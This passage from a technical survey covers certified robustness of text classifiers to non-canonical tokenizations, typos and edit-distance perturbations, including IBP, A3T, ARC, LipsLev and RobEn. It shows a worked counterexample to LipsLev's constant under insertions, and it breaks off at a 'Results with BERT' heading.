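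Another option is to prevent the model from generating non-canonical sequences. Chatzi and colleagues' method does this by excluding, at each step, every token that would make the sequence non-canonical. In their German tests, translation scores fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70 for one model and from 0.73 to 0.71 for the other. The method has no effect on token numbers that someone sends to the model.

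### How much performance models keep

To test models without re-encoding, Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow users' requests) the questions from 20 benchmarks in two segmentations. One split the canonical tokens at random into smaller ones, and the other used a separate token for every character. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar experiment in 27 languages with segmentations drawn at random from the whole graph, using six sets of tasks that included mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The table gives the average percentage of their canonical performance that the models retained.

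| Model | Tested on | Random segmentation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 benchmarks | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 benchmarks | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20 benchmarks | 73.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 76.2 | 59.0 |

These are small open models, and the figures may not hold for the largest models of late 2026. Still, it is surprising that a model can read text one character at a time when almost none of its training data was tokenized that way.

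Zheng and colleagues trace this ability to instruction tuning. Models without it produced nonsense when the prompt was split into single characters, although their answers were sometimes related to the topic. Further tests suggest that models process an unusual segmentation much like a misspelling. Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat more than 90% of non-canonically tokenized words. But they did little better than chance at identifying a misspelled word in canonical form when it was paired with a correctly spelled word in non-canonical form. A model without instruction tuning tends to continue the apparent mistakes, while a tuned model answers in normal prose.

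The averages combine tasks with very different results. Under random segmentation, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.2 percentage points on a set of easy science questions, but 16.8 on Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to. Retokenizing improved accuracy on some tasks. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

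Such gains also count as failures for a certificate, because the prediction depends on the segmentation. A model can also retain its performance while its answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a new segmentation makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. The model retains 100% of its performance, although at least 20 predictions have changed.

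Ghosh and Jyothi found that models were more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more tokens. To check whether longer sequences explained the losses, they repeated one test with segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. The loss averaged about 2.8 percentage points over 24 languages, compared with more than 6 for each model under unrestricted random segmentation. Moving token boundaries therefore lowers performance even when the length hardly changes, though by much less. The test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a segmentation of similar length usually also shares more tokens with the canonical one.

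Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions segmented in many different ways. With their best method, average accuracy across all languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% under random segmentation. Accuracy on canonical input also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the fine-tuning made the model better at the task without narrowing the gap between canonical and random segmentation.

### Random and searched segmentations

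In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success training on random segmentations. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, then tested it on segmentations drawn uniformly from the whole graph.

They compared four ways to randomize the segmentation of the training data, two of which appear in the table below. StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, so it can miss some segmentations. For example, it can't split "revolution" into re, vol, ution unless "revol" or "volution" is also a token. Uniform-K, one of their own methods, fixes the number of extra splits and uses the graph to choose uniformly among all segmentations with that number.

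| Segmentation in training | Accuracy on canonical input (%) | Change under random segmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, one split per ten tokens | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| Uniform-K, one split per ten tokens | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| StochasTok, one split per token | 95.0 | −0.3 |
| Uniform-K, one split per token | 94.8 | +2.8 |

Training on random segmentations removed almost all of the loss without lowering accuracy on canonical input. The initial loss was unusually large, probably because the task depends on seeing individual letters. In a separate test with ordinary multiple-choice questions, an 8B Llama model lost about 2 to 7 points.

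Including random segmentations only in pre-training, or only in the prompt's worked examples, helped less than fine-tuning. Random segmentation lowered the 8B model's accuracy on the letter questions from 83.9% to 70.3% when the prompt had ten worked examples in canonical form, and from 87.7% to 81.8% when the examples were tokenized with StochasTok.

Steger and colleagues then searched for segmentations that produce a wrong answer. The accuracy of the model trained only on canonical input fell from 94% to 6.1%, while the Uniform-K model reached 69.6%. Segmentations found by search reduce accuracy far more than random ones do, even for a model that random ones barely affect. The accuracies measured under search are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because the search examines only part of the graph.

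High average performance therefore cannot replace a certificate. If one segmentation in a million changes the label, five random samples will include none of these 99.9995% of the time, yet a sentence with 10⁶⁰ segmentations would have 10⁵⁴ of them.

### Can a proof cover every segmentation?

The graph suggests a way to find the worst segmentation without trying them all. For some simple classifiers it works exactly. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each token and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. The scores for the toy vocabulary are:

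| l | o | w | e | r | lo | low | er | we |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The canonical segmentation, low, er, scores 1.3. A program finds the lowest score by working backwards through the graph and keeping the smallest total from each node to the end. The lowest score is −0.4, for l, o, we, r, so no certificate can cover all eight segmentations. If "we" scored 0 instead, the lowest score would be 0.1, and a single pass would certify all eight.

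The random test of Zheng and colleagues would have missed this failure because it only splits canonical tokens further. Both segmentations with a negative score contain the token "we", which crosses the boundary between the canonical tokens "low" and "er".

In a transformer, a token's effect depends on all the other tokens, so the program can't keep just one minimum per node. Geh and colleagues proved that, for language models in general, deciding whether any segmentation of a string has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, even though the graph is small. Their theorem is about a string's probability rather than a classifier's margin, but it makes a fast exact method for transformers unlikely.

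Steger and colleagues prove an upper bound that holds for every segmentation within *k* token edits, where only insertions count. For a transformer with one layer, the bound is

*γ* = √2 ‖*W*‖ (*d*/(*d* − 1))² *C*₁*C*₂ √*k*.

Here *W* is the table of embeddings, *d* is the length of each vector, and *C*₁*C*₂ reflects how strongly the attention layer can amplify a change. Allowing four times as many edits doubles the bound. *γ* limits the worst change in output averaged over all input texts, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular text keeps its label.

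None of these papers certifies a network over all segmentations of a string. One possible approach, inferred here and not tested, is to combine the graph with the interval bounds that Jia and colleagues used for synonyms. A verifier would treat each possible number of tokens separately. For example, "lower" can be split into three tokens as "lo, w, er", "lo, we, r" or "low, e, r", so the first token is lo or low, the second is w, we or e, and the third is er or r. The verifier would draw a box around the vectors of the possible tokens at each position and compute bounds on the output. A string of *n* characters has at most *n* possible token counts, so *n* such computations would cover every segmentation.

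The resulting certificate would be sound but probably hard to obtain. The three boxes allow 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, only three of which spell "lower". In a long text, the tenth token could come from many places in the text, so its box would need to contain many unrelated tokens. The method is therefore most likely to work for short strings and for networks trained to have tight bounds.

For some languages, a program could try every segmentation. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost entirely into single characters, which leaves few alternatives. Ghosh and Jyothi's average for Gujarati sentences corresponds to about 13 segmentations under Qwen3's tokenizer and about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma 3's. Many Armenian sentences have only one segmentation under Qwen3's tokenizer. However, Ghosh and Jyothi define segmentations in terms of characters, and a byte-level vocabulary may also allow a character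 to be split into its bytes. An exhaustive check would have to include those segmentations too. To cover typos as well, the program would have to repeat the check for every changed string.

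## Deterministic certificates over characters

A network that reads text one character at a time avoids many of these difficulties. Its tokenizer only replaces each character with a number, so every string has a single segmentation and one substituted character changes one number. A proof about the network's numeric inputs therefore applies directly to strings. The main remaining problem is that inserting or deleting a character changes the text's length and shifts every character after it.

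### One possible typo per letter

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CERT-ED) verified character-level networks in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), published the same year as Jia and colleagues' work on word substitutions. They trained shallow CNNs on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The attacker could replace up to *δ* letters, each with one fixed neighbour on an American keyboard.

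A box around all allowed characters would permit every letter to change at once. To make use of the limit *δ*, Huang and colleagues draw a different region. Let *x* be the character vectors of the sentence joined end to end, and let *p*₁, …, *p_M* be the same list after each possible single typo. The region consists of all weighted averages of *x* and the *M* points

*x* + *δ*(*pₘ* − *x*).

For *δ* = 2, the midpoint between the first two of these points is *x* + (*p*₁ − *x*) + (*p*₂ − *x*). If the two typos are in different positions, this midpoint is exactly the vector of the sentence with both typos. The region contains every combination of up to *δ* typos, and the program only has to compute its corners.

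Suppose a classifier adds up scores for 20 letters and the total is 3. A typo in one particular letter would lower the total by 1.2, and a typo in any other would lower it by 0.3, so the worst pair of typos lowers it by 1.5. The region allows a drop of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which is less than 3, so the text gets a certificate for two typos. A box allows all 20 typos together, a drop of 6.9, so the text gets no certificate.

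In a real network, the program passes every corner through the first layer and records the smallest and largest values of each activation. IBP then carries these bounds through the remaining layers. As in Jia and colleagues' work, training on the resulting bound makes the networks verifiable.

Huang and colleagues compared this training with three alternatives. Adversarial training used strings found by HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to estimate which changes do the most harm. They also ran each network on every allowed combination of typos to find the exact share of robust predictions. The table gives percentages for up to three typos on SST and up to two on AG News.

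| Training | SST, clean | SST, HotFlip | SST, exhaustive | AG News, clean | AG News, HotFlip | AG News, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random typos added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| On the IBP bound | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On SST, the adversarially trained network reached 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, the attack used in its training, but an exhaustive check found that only 25.8% of its predictions were correct under every combination of typos. HotFlip missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" could flip a prediction from negative to positive. The network trained on the bound had the same accuracy under the attack and the exhaustive check. Its accuracy on unmodified text was 5.6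 points lower than with normal training.

The exhaustive check was possible only because the perturbation sets were small. The "million times" sentence has 26 letters with one substitute each, so there are 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 ways to make one, two or three typos. The longest SST sentence had 206 variants at *δ* = 1, counting the original, and about 1.4 million at *δ* = 3. AG News sentences had up to 722 variants at *δ* = 1 and 260,282 at *δ* = 2, and there were too many to check at *δ* = 3.

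For "I hate this so much!", the same rule would allow 15 single typos out of the 1,880 possible character substitutions. If the fixed substitute for "a" is "s", a certificate covers "hste" but not "hqte", although "q" is also next to "a" on the keyboard. It doesn't cover a missing or doubled letter either.

### Rules for insertions, deletions and swaps

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a language for describing larger perturbation sets. Each rule has a pattern, a list of replacements for whatever matches it, and a maximum number of uses. For example, a rule that deletes up to two stop words (common words such as "are" and "at") can turn "They are at school" into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school", or leave it unchanged.

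Rules can be combined, but no two may change the same part of the text. If one rule replaces "nice" with "pleasant" and another swaps neighbouring vowels, the second rule can't then swap the e and a of "pleasant".

Their training method, A3T, bounds the effect of some rules and searches through the effects of others:

| Rule | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| Replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard | Bound |
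| Replace a word with a synonym | Bound |
| Swap two adjacent characters | Search |
| Delete a character | Search |
| Insert a keyboard neighbour after a character | Search |
| Delete a stop word | Search |
| Duplicate a word | Search |

For each training text, the program looks for the most harmful strings that the search rules can produce. It then builds the region that Huang and colleagues use around each of these strings, to cover all allowed substitutions, and computes an upper bound on the loss. Training minimizes the largest of these bounds. But the search may miss the worst insertion or deletion, so the result is not a proven upper bound for the whole perturbation set.

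Swaps keep the length fixed, so IBP could in principle bound them too. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on SST with one swap and one substitution, clean accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 77.0% for normal training. The region was too large for training to separate the two labels well.

To measure robustness, they ran the networks on every string the rules allow. The table shows the percentage of texts that the character-level networks classified correctly under every change. The AG News tests allowed up to two uses of each rule, all within the first 30 characters. The SST tests allowed one use of each rule, anywhere in the sentence.

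| Training | AG News, delete and substitute | AG News, insert and substitute | SST, delete and substitute | SST, insert and substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.5 | 59.0 | 25.8 | 24.4 |
| With HotFlip strings | 82.7 | 82.6 | 38.0 | 33.4 |
| A3T with exhaustive search in training | 86.2 | 86.5 | 44.8 | 55.2 |

A3T made the networks more robust than HotFlip training did, most clearly for insertions on SST. The certificate for each text counted in the table comes from the exhaustive check rather than from the training method. Such checks quickly become impractical. Zhang and colleagues calculate that up to four deletions and one keyboard substitution in a text of 300 characters can produce more than 20 billion strings.

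### A proof that allows the length to change

A year later, the same researchers introduced ARC, a method for proving the robustness of LSTMs to these rules (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*). An LSTM reads a text one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. This state has the same number of coordinates however many symbols the network has read, so one box can contain the states from strings of different lengths. This lets ARC handle insertions and deletions.

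Their example is the text "to the movie", with one rule that can delete "to" or "the" and another that can replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". If each rule applies at most once, there are three choices for the deletion and three for the last word, or nine strings. ARC avoids processing them one by one by grouping states according to three things: how many original words the program has dealt with (*j*), how many words the network has read (*i*), and how often each rule has applied. Every state in a group arises in one of two ways:

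1. Original word *j* stays unchanged. The program takes the group for *i* − 1 and *j* − 1 with the same rule counts, and the network reads word *j*.
2. A rule has just replaced *s* original words with *t* new ones. The program takes the group for *i* − *t* and *j* − *s* with one fewer use of that rule, and the network reads the *t* new words.

After the program processes "to the" with exactly one deletion, the group contains two states, one from deleting "to" and reading "the", and the other from reading "to" and deleting "the". The program computes a box containing both. When it processes "movie" once from this box, the result covers both "the movie" and "to movie". Similarly, a box around the vectors of "film" and "movies" covers both substitutes in one step.

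The bounds inside the LSTM come from Jia and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues prove that the final boxes contain the state of every string in the perturbation set, so a safe bound on the loss over these boxes is a deterministic certificate. The number of LSTM steps grows in proportion to the length of the text, the number of rules and the product of the rules' limits.

Merging states makes the bounds less precise. If one coordinate lies in [1, 2] for one group of strings and in [10, 12] for another, the merged interval is [1, 12], which includes the values between 2 and 10 that no string produces. This imprecision can grow with every symbol the network processes, so ARC also relies on training the network with its own bound.

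The symbols can be characters instead of words. Three separate proofs would then cover every one-character edit to a string, each using one rule to replace any character, delete any character or insert any character next to an existing one. (A single proof using all three rules would also cover combinations of up to one edit of each kind.) This application is an inference from the rule language. The boxes would have to contain the vectors of the whole alphabet, so the bounds would probably be much looser than for short lists of synonyms.

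### Why interval bounds struggle with edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. With 95 keyboard characters, "I hate this so much!" has 3,875 strings at distance 1, made by 1,880 substitutions, 1,975 distinct insertions and 20 deletions. A program can pad these strings to the same length, use them as the corners of a region and apply IBP. Huang and colleagues' method no longer works at distance 2, because insertions do not add up the way substitutions do.

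The text "cd", padded with two blanks to "cd__", is enough to show this. Each character becomes a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and the rule allows only insertions of z, though any letter except c would work. One insertion gives "zcd_", "czd_" or "cdz_". Neither the original nor any of these strings has a c in third position, so every corner of the doubled region has a 0 for c there, as does every weighted average of the corners. But two insertions at the front give "zzcd", which has a 1 there. The region doesn't contain this string, so a proof over the region doesn't cover it.

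When substitutions are unrestricted, the region still contains every string it must cover, but it has a corner for every character of the alphabet at every position. The first-layer bounds must allow for the most extreme of these characters, which makes all later bounds loose. The corners also take a lot of computation. According to Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, the perturbation sets for SST and AG News contain 33,742 and 85,686 strings at Levenshtein distance 1, compared with at most 206 and 722 in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

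### A limit on the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, take an approach that avoids listing the changed strings. Their method, LipsLev, computes a number *G* that is meant to limit how much one character edit can change the margin between two labels. If *g*(*S*) is the margin for string *S* and *d* is the Levenshtein distance, then

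|*g*(*S*) − *g*(*S′*)| ≤ *G* · *d*(*S*, *S′*).

*G* is a Lipschitz constant of the classifier. The certified radius is ⌊*g*(*S*)/*G*⌋, where *g*(*S*) is the margin, or the smallest such value if there are several other labels. With a margin of 2.6 and *G* = 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, but three could lower it to −0.4, so the radius is 2. If the margin is a multiple of *G*, the last edit within this radius could produce a tie, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues require the margin to be strictly greater than *kG* for a radius *k*.

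Levenshtein distance applies to strings, but the layers of a network pass on sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore measures the distance between these sequences by the edit distance with real penalty (ERP), which is the smallest total penalty for turning one sequence into the other. Replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its own length. For example, the distance between (2, 5) and (2, 4, 1) is 2, because replacing the 5 with 4 adds 1 and inserting the 1 adds another 1.

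LipsLev applies to convolutional networks that add up the outputs of their last convolutional layer over all positions. Each step of the network gets its own constant:

| Step | Constant |
|---|---|
| Replace each character with its vector | The largest length of any character vector, or the largest distance between two of them if that is greater |
| Convolution | The sum of the norms of the weight matrices, one for each position in the window |
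| ReLU | 1 |
| Add up the outputs over all positions | 1 |
| Compare the scores of two labels | The length of the difference between their weight vectors |

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *G* is the product of all the constants. If the constants are 1.2 for the character vectors, 1.5 for a single convolution and 0.8 for the labels, then *G* = 1.44. A margin of 2.6 would now certify only one edit, since 2.6/1.44 is about 1.8.

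Multiplying worst cases can make *G* large even for a network that is fairly robust, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues train classifiers with *G* = 1 and encourage large margins within that limit. Computing the certificate then takes one run of the network on the original text. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, describes the small amount of computation as their main advantage over verifiers and randomized smoothing.

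### A problem with insertions and deletions

The constant for convolutions is large enough for substitutions. A changed character occupies each position of the window once as the window slides past, so each weight matrix contributes once. An insertion also changes which characters share a window, and a hand calculation shows that the constant can then be too small.

The ERP distance between two sequences is zero if they differ only by an inserted zero vector. But inserting a zero vector between two others separates them, so a convolution that combines neighbours gives a different output. The convolution therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant under this distance.

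The same effect can occur with ordinary letters. Suppose a network has one convolutional filter with a window of seven letters, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. In each window, the filter subtracts the seventh letter's value from the first letter's, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The constants are 1 for the letters, 1 + 1 = 2 for the filter and 1 for the output, so *G* = 2.

In "abababababab", the first and seventh letters of every complete window are equal, so these windows add nothing to the score. Inserting an a in the middle gives "abababaababab", where three complete windows begin with a and end with b. Windows that extend past the ends of the text contribute the same amount before and after, so the score rises by 3, which is more than *G* allows for one edit.

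A larger version produces an invalid certificate. The window now has 21 letters, and a second filter counts the a's. The margin is 0.9 times this count minus the output of the first filter. For 20 repetitions of "ab", the margin is 18 − 10 = 8. If vector length is measured by the largest coordinate, *G* is 3.8, and the formula certifies two edits. But inserting one a in the middle changes the margin to 18.9 − 20 = −1.1, which flips the label.

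For a network with one convolutional layer, a larger constant repairs the proof. If the windows before and after an insertion are aligned by their left ends, the first affected window differs in its last position, the next in its last two, and so on, until the window that starts with the new character, which has no counterpart. The weight matrix for position *j* therefore contributes up to *j* times. If the windows are aligned by their right ends, it contributes up to *q* + 1 − *j* times, where *q* is the window width. The smaller of the two totals is at most (*q* + 1)/2 times the original constant.

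In the seven-letter example, this factor is 4 and *G* becomes 8, well above the actual change of 3. With a window of ten characters, the factor is 5.5, so certifying the same radius would require 5.5 times the margin. Networks with several convolutional layers need a separate argument.

These examples show that the published formula cannot guarantee a radius that includes insertions and deletions. They use artificial filters and do not show that any certificate in the experiments was wrong. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review that corrects several other published constants, repeats the theorem unchanged.

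### Results on AG News

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one network for each of three measures of vector length. The measure *p* = 1 adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, *p* = 2 is ordinary length, and *p* = ∞ takes the largest absolute value. The table gives the percentage of texts that were correct without changes, correct under all single edits, and verified by each method.

| Measure | Clean | Exhaustive, distance 1 | IBP, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 2 |
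|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 69.63 | 54.43 | 18.93 | 34.50 | 12.53 |
| *p* = 2 | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| *p* = ∞ | 65.23 | 47.87 | 27.77 | 32.33 | 11.60 |

For *p* = 2, the exhaustive check shows that 62.07% of texts keep the correct label under any one-character edit, while LipsLev certifies 38.80%. The 23-point gap consists of robust predictions whose margin is too small for the formula to certify. These totals are consistent with the LipsLev certificates at distance 1 being correct but can't confirm it, because they don't show whether every certified text also passed the exhaustive check.

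At distance 2, the exhaustive check ran out of time. The search-based attack Charmer left 46.47% of predictions correct for *p* = 2, which is an upper limit on the true figure. The reported 13.93% would be a lower limit if *G* were valid for all edits. Because of the problem with insertions, establishing a lower limit would require checking the individual certificates or recalculating with a larger constant.

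For *p* = 2, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 seconds for IBP. IBP saved no time over the exhaustive check because it too has to process every changed string in its first layer. It also verified fewer than half as many texts.

The limit on *G* appears to lower accuracy. The best of the three networks classified 74.80% of unchanged texts correctly, compared with 87.6% for Huang and colleagues' IBP-trained character network on the same dataset. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

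### Characters outside the alphabet

LipsLev's theorem concerns strings over an alphabet of the characters that occur in the dataset after conversion to lowercase. If a Cyrillic а or a zero-width space never occurs in the dataset, the network has no vector for it, and the guarantee depends on how the program handles characters outside the alphabet.

| What the program does with an unlisted character | A Cyrillic а replaces the a in "hate" | A zero-width space appears inside "hate" |
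|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | One deletion | No change |
| Replaces it with a shared unknown symbol | One substitution | One insertion |
| Rejects the text | No prediction | No prediction |

With either of the first two treatments, one code-point edit to the raw string causes at most one edit in the string that the network reads. A radius that is valid over the small alphabet is therefore valid for all of Unicode, even though the dataset contains only a few of its characters. The calculation of *G* must include the unknown symbol's vector. If that vector is all zeros, *G* doesn't change, because the constant for the character vectors already accounts for each vector's distance from zero.

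This makes a character-level certificate better suited to look-alike characters than one over synonym lists. A small alphabet is a weakness only if the program's behaviour is unspecified or the engineer verifies one treatment and deploys another.

Other preprocessing steps can still turn one edit into several, as NFKC does with the Arabic character U+FDFA. Lowercasing usually replaces one code point with another, but it turns the Turkish capital İ into an i followed by a combining dot, so inserting İ can count as two edits after lowercasing.

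Cutting texts to a maximum length has a similar effect. If a network reads only the first 300 characters of a longer text, inserting a character near the start also pushes the 300th out of view. The network's input then differs by an insertion and a deletion, so a radius of 1 doesn't cover the change. Deleting a character likewise brings a new one into view at the end. Halving the radius and rounding down allows for this, since each edit to the full text causes at most two edits to the part the network reads.

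### Obstacles to certifying transformers

Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers. Most transformers use a tokenizer whose effect on edit distance was unknown, character-level models were less accurate than those with larger tokens, and self-attention had no suitable Lipschitz bound.

Nidhögg's theorems have since addressed part of the first obstacle by showing which merge lists have a finite amplification constant, but the general bounds are far too large to use. Typical effects are much smaller than the worst case. *When Is Noise Response Universal* (2026) measured token edit distance under random noise for five tokenizers. At a noise level of 0.1, character noise caused 0.66 to 0.86 token edits per original token, while word noise caused 0.09 to 0.11.

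Character noise thus changed the tokens about six to ten times as much, but changing a tenth of the characters in a text also takes many more edits than changing a tenth of its words. If a tenth of the characters changed and a token averages four or five characters, the figures correspond to roughly 1.3 to 2.2 token edits per character edit. This average is encouraging for ordinary typos, but a certificate requires the maximum number of token edits that a character edit can cause.

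Byte-level language models have no tokenizer. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from December 2024, performed about as well as comparable models with tokenizers at sizes of up to 8 billion parameters. In 2025, H-Net learned to group bytes as part of its training, and the Allen Institute for AI converted existing Olmo models into byte-level models called Bolmo. Low accuracy is therefore no longer a general argument against reading text in small units. One code-point edit takes at most four byte edits, so a certificate that covers 4k byte edits also covers k code-point edits.

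None of these models comes with a robustness certificate. They also still split text into larger pieces, but they do it inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer, for example, uses a small model to estimate how predictable the next byte is and starts a new group where that byte is hard to predict. A typo can change these estimates and move the group boundaries, which can change the number of vectors the main transformer receives. A verifier would have to account for every grouping an allowed edit could produce.

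Self-attention remains the hardest obstacle. Brau and colleagues note that the standard layers of feed-forward networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but make an exception for attention. A simple case shows the reason. Suppose one position has the value *x* and attends to two others, with values 0 and *t*. If the attention scores are 0 and *xt*, the weighted average is

*t* · e^(*xt*) / (1 + e^(*xt*)).

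At *x* = 0, this output changes at a rate of *t*²/4. The rate is 1 for *t* = 2 and 100 for *t* = 20, so no single constant works for every *t*. A finite constant exists if the network keeps all values below a fixed limit. But a bound for the whole network multiplies the constants of its layers, so two layers with a constant of 100 each give 10,000.

Even a small constant of this kind would not be enough for character edits, because such constants usually apply only to sequences of the same length. An inserted character adds a position to which every other position can attend, and may also change the position number of everything after it. The bound of Steger and colleagues allows token insertions but limits only an average over texts. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described LipsLev as a first step for text.

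## Exhaustive certificates from encodings that merge misspellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) made exhaustive checks feasible for much larger perturbation sets by reducing the number of different inputs that reach the classifier. The paper's method, RobEn, uses an encoder to replace each word with a code before classification. Most misspellings of a word get the same code as the word itself. A sentence with millions of misspelled versions may then produce only a handful of code sequences, so a program can run the classifier on all of them.

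### The allowed typos

The attacker may edit every word in the sentence, but only once each. An edit can insert a lowercase letter, delete a character, replace a character with a letter, or swap two adjacent characters, but it must leave the word's first and last characters unchanged. In an example from Jones and colleagues, "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable".

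A word with *m* ≥ 1 inner letters, no two neighbouring ones equal, has 52*m* + 26 allowed spellings, counting the original. For the four words of the example, this gives 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 strings, the number Jones and colleagues report. A film review in their tests has 10⁹⁷ such strings on average.

Despite its size, the set leaves out many small changes. If the exclamation mark counts as a separate piece, "I hate this so much!" has six inner letters, so the set contains 150 of the sentence's 1,880 single-character substitutions. The certified radius in edit distance is zero because changing the first letter of one word produces a string outside the set.

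### Which words share a code

The encoder has a vocabulary of 100,000 frequent English words, divided into clusters. All words in a cluster get the same code, the most frequent word in the cluster. BERT therefore still receives ordinary English words and can use what it learned in pre-training.

A misspelling outside the vocabulary may be one typo away from several words. For example, "aet" could come from "at" or "abet". The encoder gives it the code of the most frequent candidate, here "at". A string that isn't a typo of any vocabulary word becomes BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word.

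The clusters have to balance stability, which means that a word and its typos reach few different codes, with fidelity, which means that different words keep different codes. Giving every word the same code would maximize stability, but the model could no longer tell words apart.

The simpler of the two clustering methods maximizes stability. It links any two words that share a typo and puts all words connected by a chain of links into one cluster. "At" and "about" share no typo, but both share one with "abet", so all three get the same code. Jia and colleagues encountered the same chaining problem when they considered merging synonyms.

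The other method, agglomerative clustering, gives each clustering a score. Let *ρ*(*w*) be the frequency of word *w*, and *B*(*w*) the set of codes that *w* and its typos can reach. Each word has a vector *v*(*w*) with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and *μ*(*w*) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. Then

Stab = −Σ *ρ*(*w*) |*B*(*w*)|,

Fid = −Σ *ρ*(*w*) ‖*v*(*w*) − *μ*(*w*)‖²,

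and the score is *γ* Fid + (1 − *γ*) Stab. The program starts with every word in its own cluster and keeps merging the pair of clusters that raises the score most, until no merge raises it. Jones and colleagues set *γ* to 0.3.

Merging two single words with frequencies *p* and *q* lowers Fid by 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), which is about twice the frequency of the rarer word if the other is much more common. Merging a rare word therefore lowers Fid only slightly. Suppose "at" occurs 50 times in a sample of text, "about" 20 times and "abet" once. Before any merging, typos can give "abet" any of three codes.

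- Merging "abet" with "about" raises Stab by 1 and lowers Fid by 1.90. The score changes by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.90 = +0.13, so the program merges them.
- Adding "at" to this cluster would raise Stab by another 1 but lower Fid by 28.2. The score would fall by 7.8, so "at" keeps its own code.

"Abet" can still reach two codes, its own cluster's and that of "at". A certificate has to take both into account.

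### From codes to a certificate

Take the sentence "my aunt was great" and a toy vocabulary of six words, each with its own code: my, at, aunt, was, great and greet. "At" is more frequent than "aunt", and "great" is more frequent than "greet".

| Word | Allowed spellings | Codes they reach |
|---|---|---|
| my | 27 | my |
| aunt | 130 | aunt; at (from "ant" and "aut") |
| was | 78 | was |
| great | 182 | great; greet (from "greet") |

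The sentence has 27 × 130 × 78 × 182 = 49,827,960 allowed versions, but they produce only 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 code sequences:

1. my aunt was great
2. my at was great
3. my aunt was greet
4. my at was greet

If the model labels all four sequences "positive", the sentence has a deterministic certificate for almost 50 million strings. If it labels the last one "negative", the sentence isn't robust, because a writer can produce that sequence by typing "my ant was greet". This check certifies every robust text, because the encoder treats each word separately and every combination of codes comes from some allowed string. Interval bounds may fail to certify some robust texts.

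The proof also holds when the code sequences have different numbers of tokens. BERT's tokenizer runs after the encoder, so the program tokenizes each sequence as usual and runs the complete model on it.

Jones and colleagues enumerated each text's code sequences, but stopped if there were more than 10,000 and treated the text as not robust. This happened for 0.009% of test inputs. With agglomerative clusters, 25% to 66% of inputs had just one code sequence, depending on the task, with an average of 45.9%. For these inputs, a single run determines whether they are robust. The simpler clusters raised the average to 61.9%. It stays below 100% because a word outside the vocabulary, such as a rare name, becomes the mask token, while a typo in it may get the code of a vocabulary word.

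### Results with BERT

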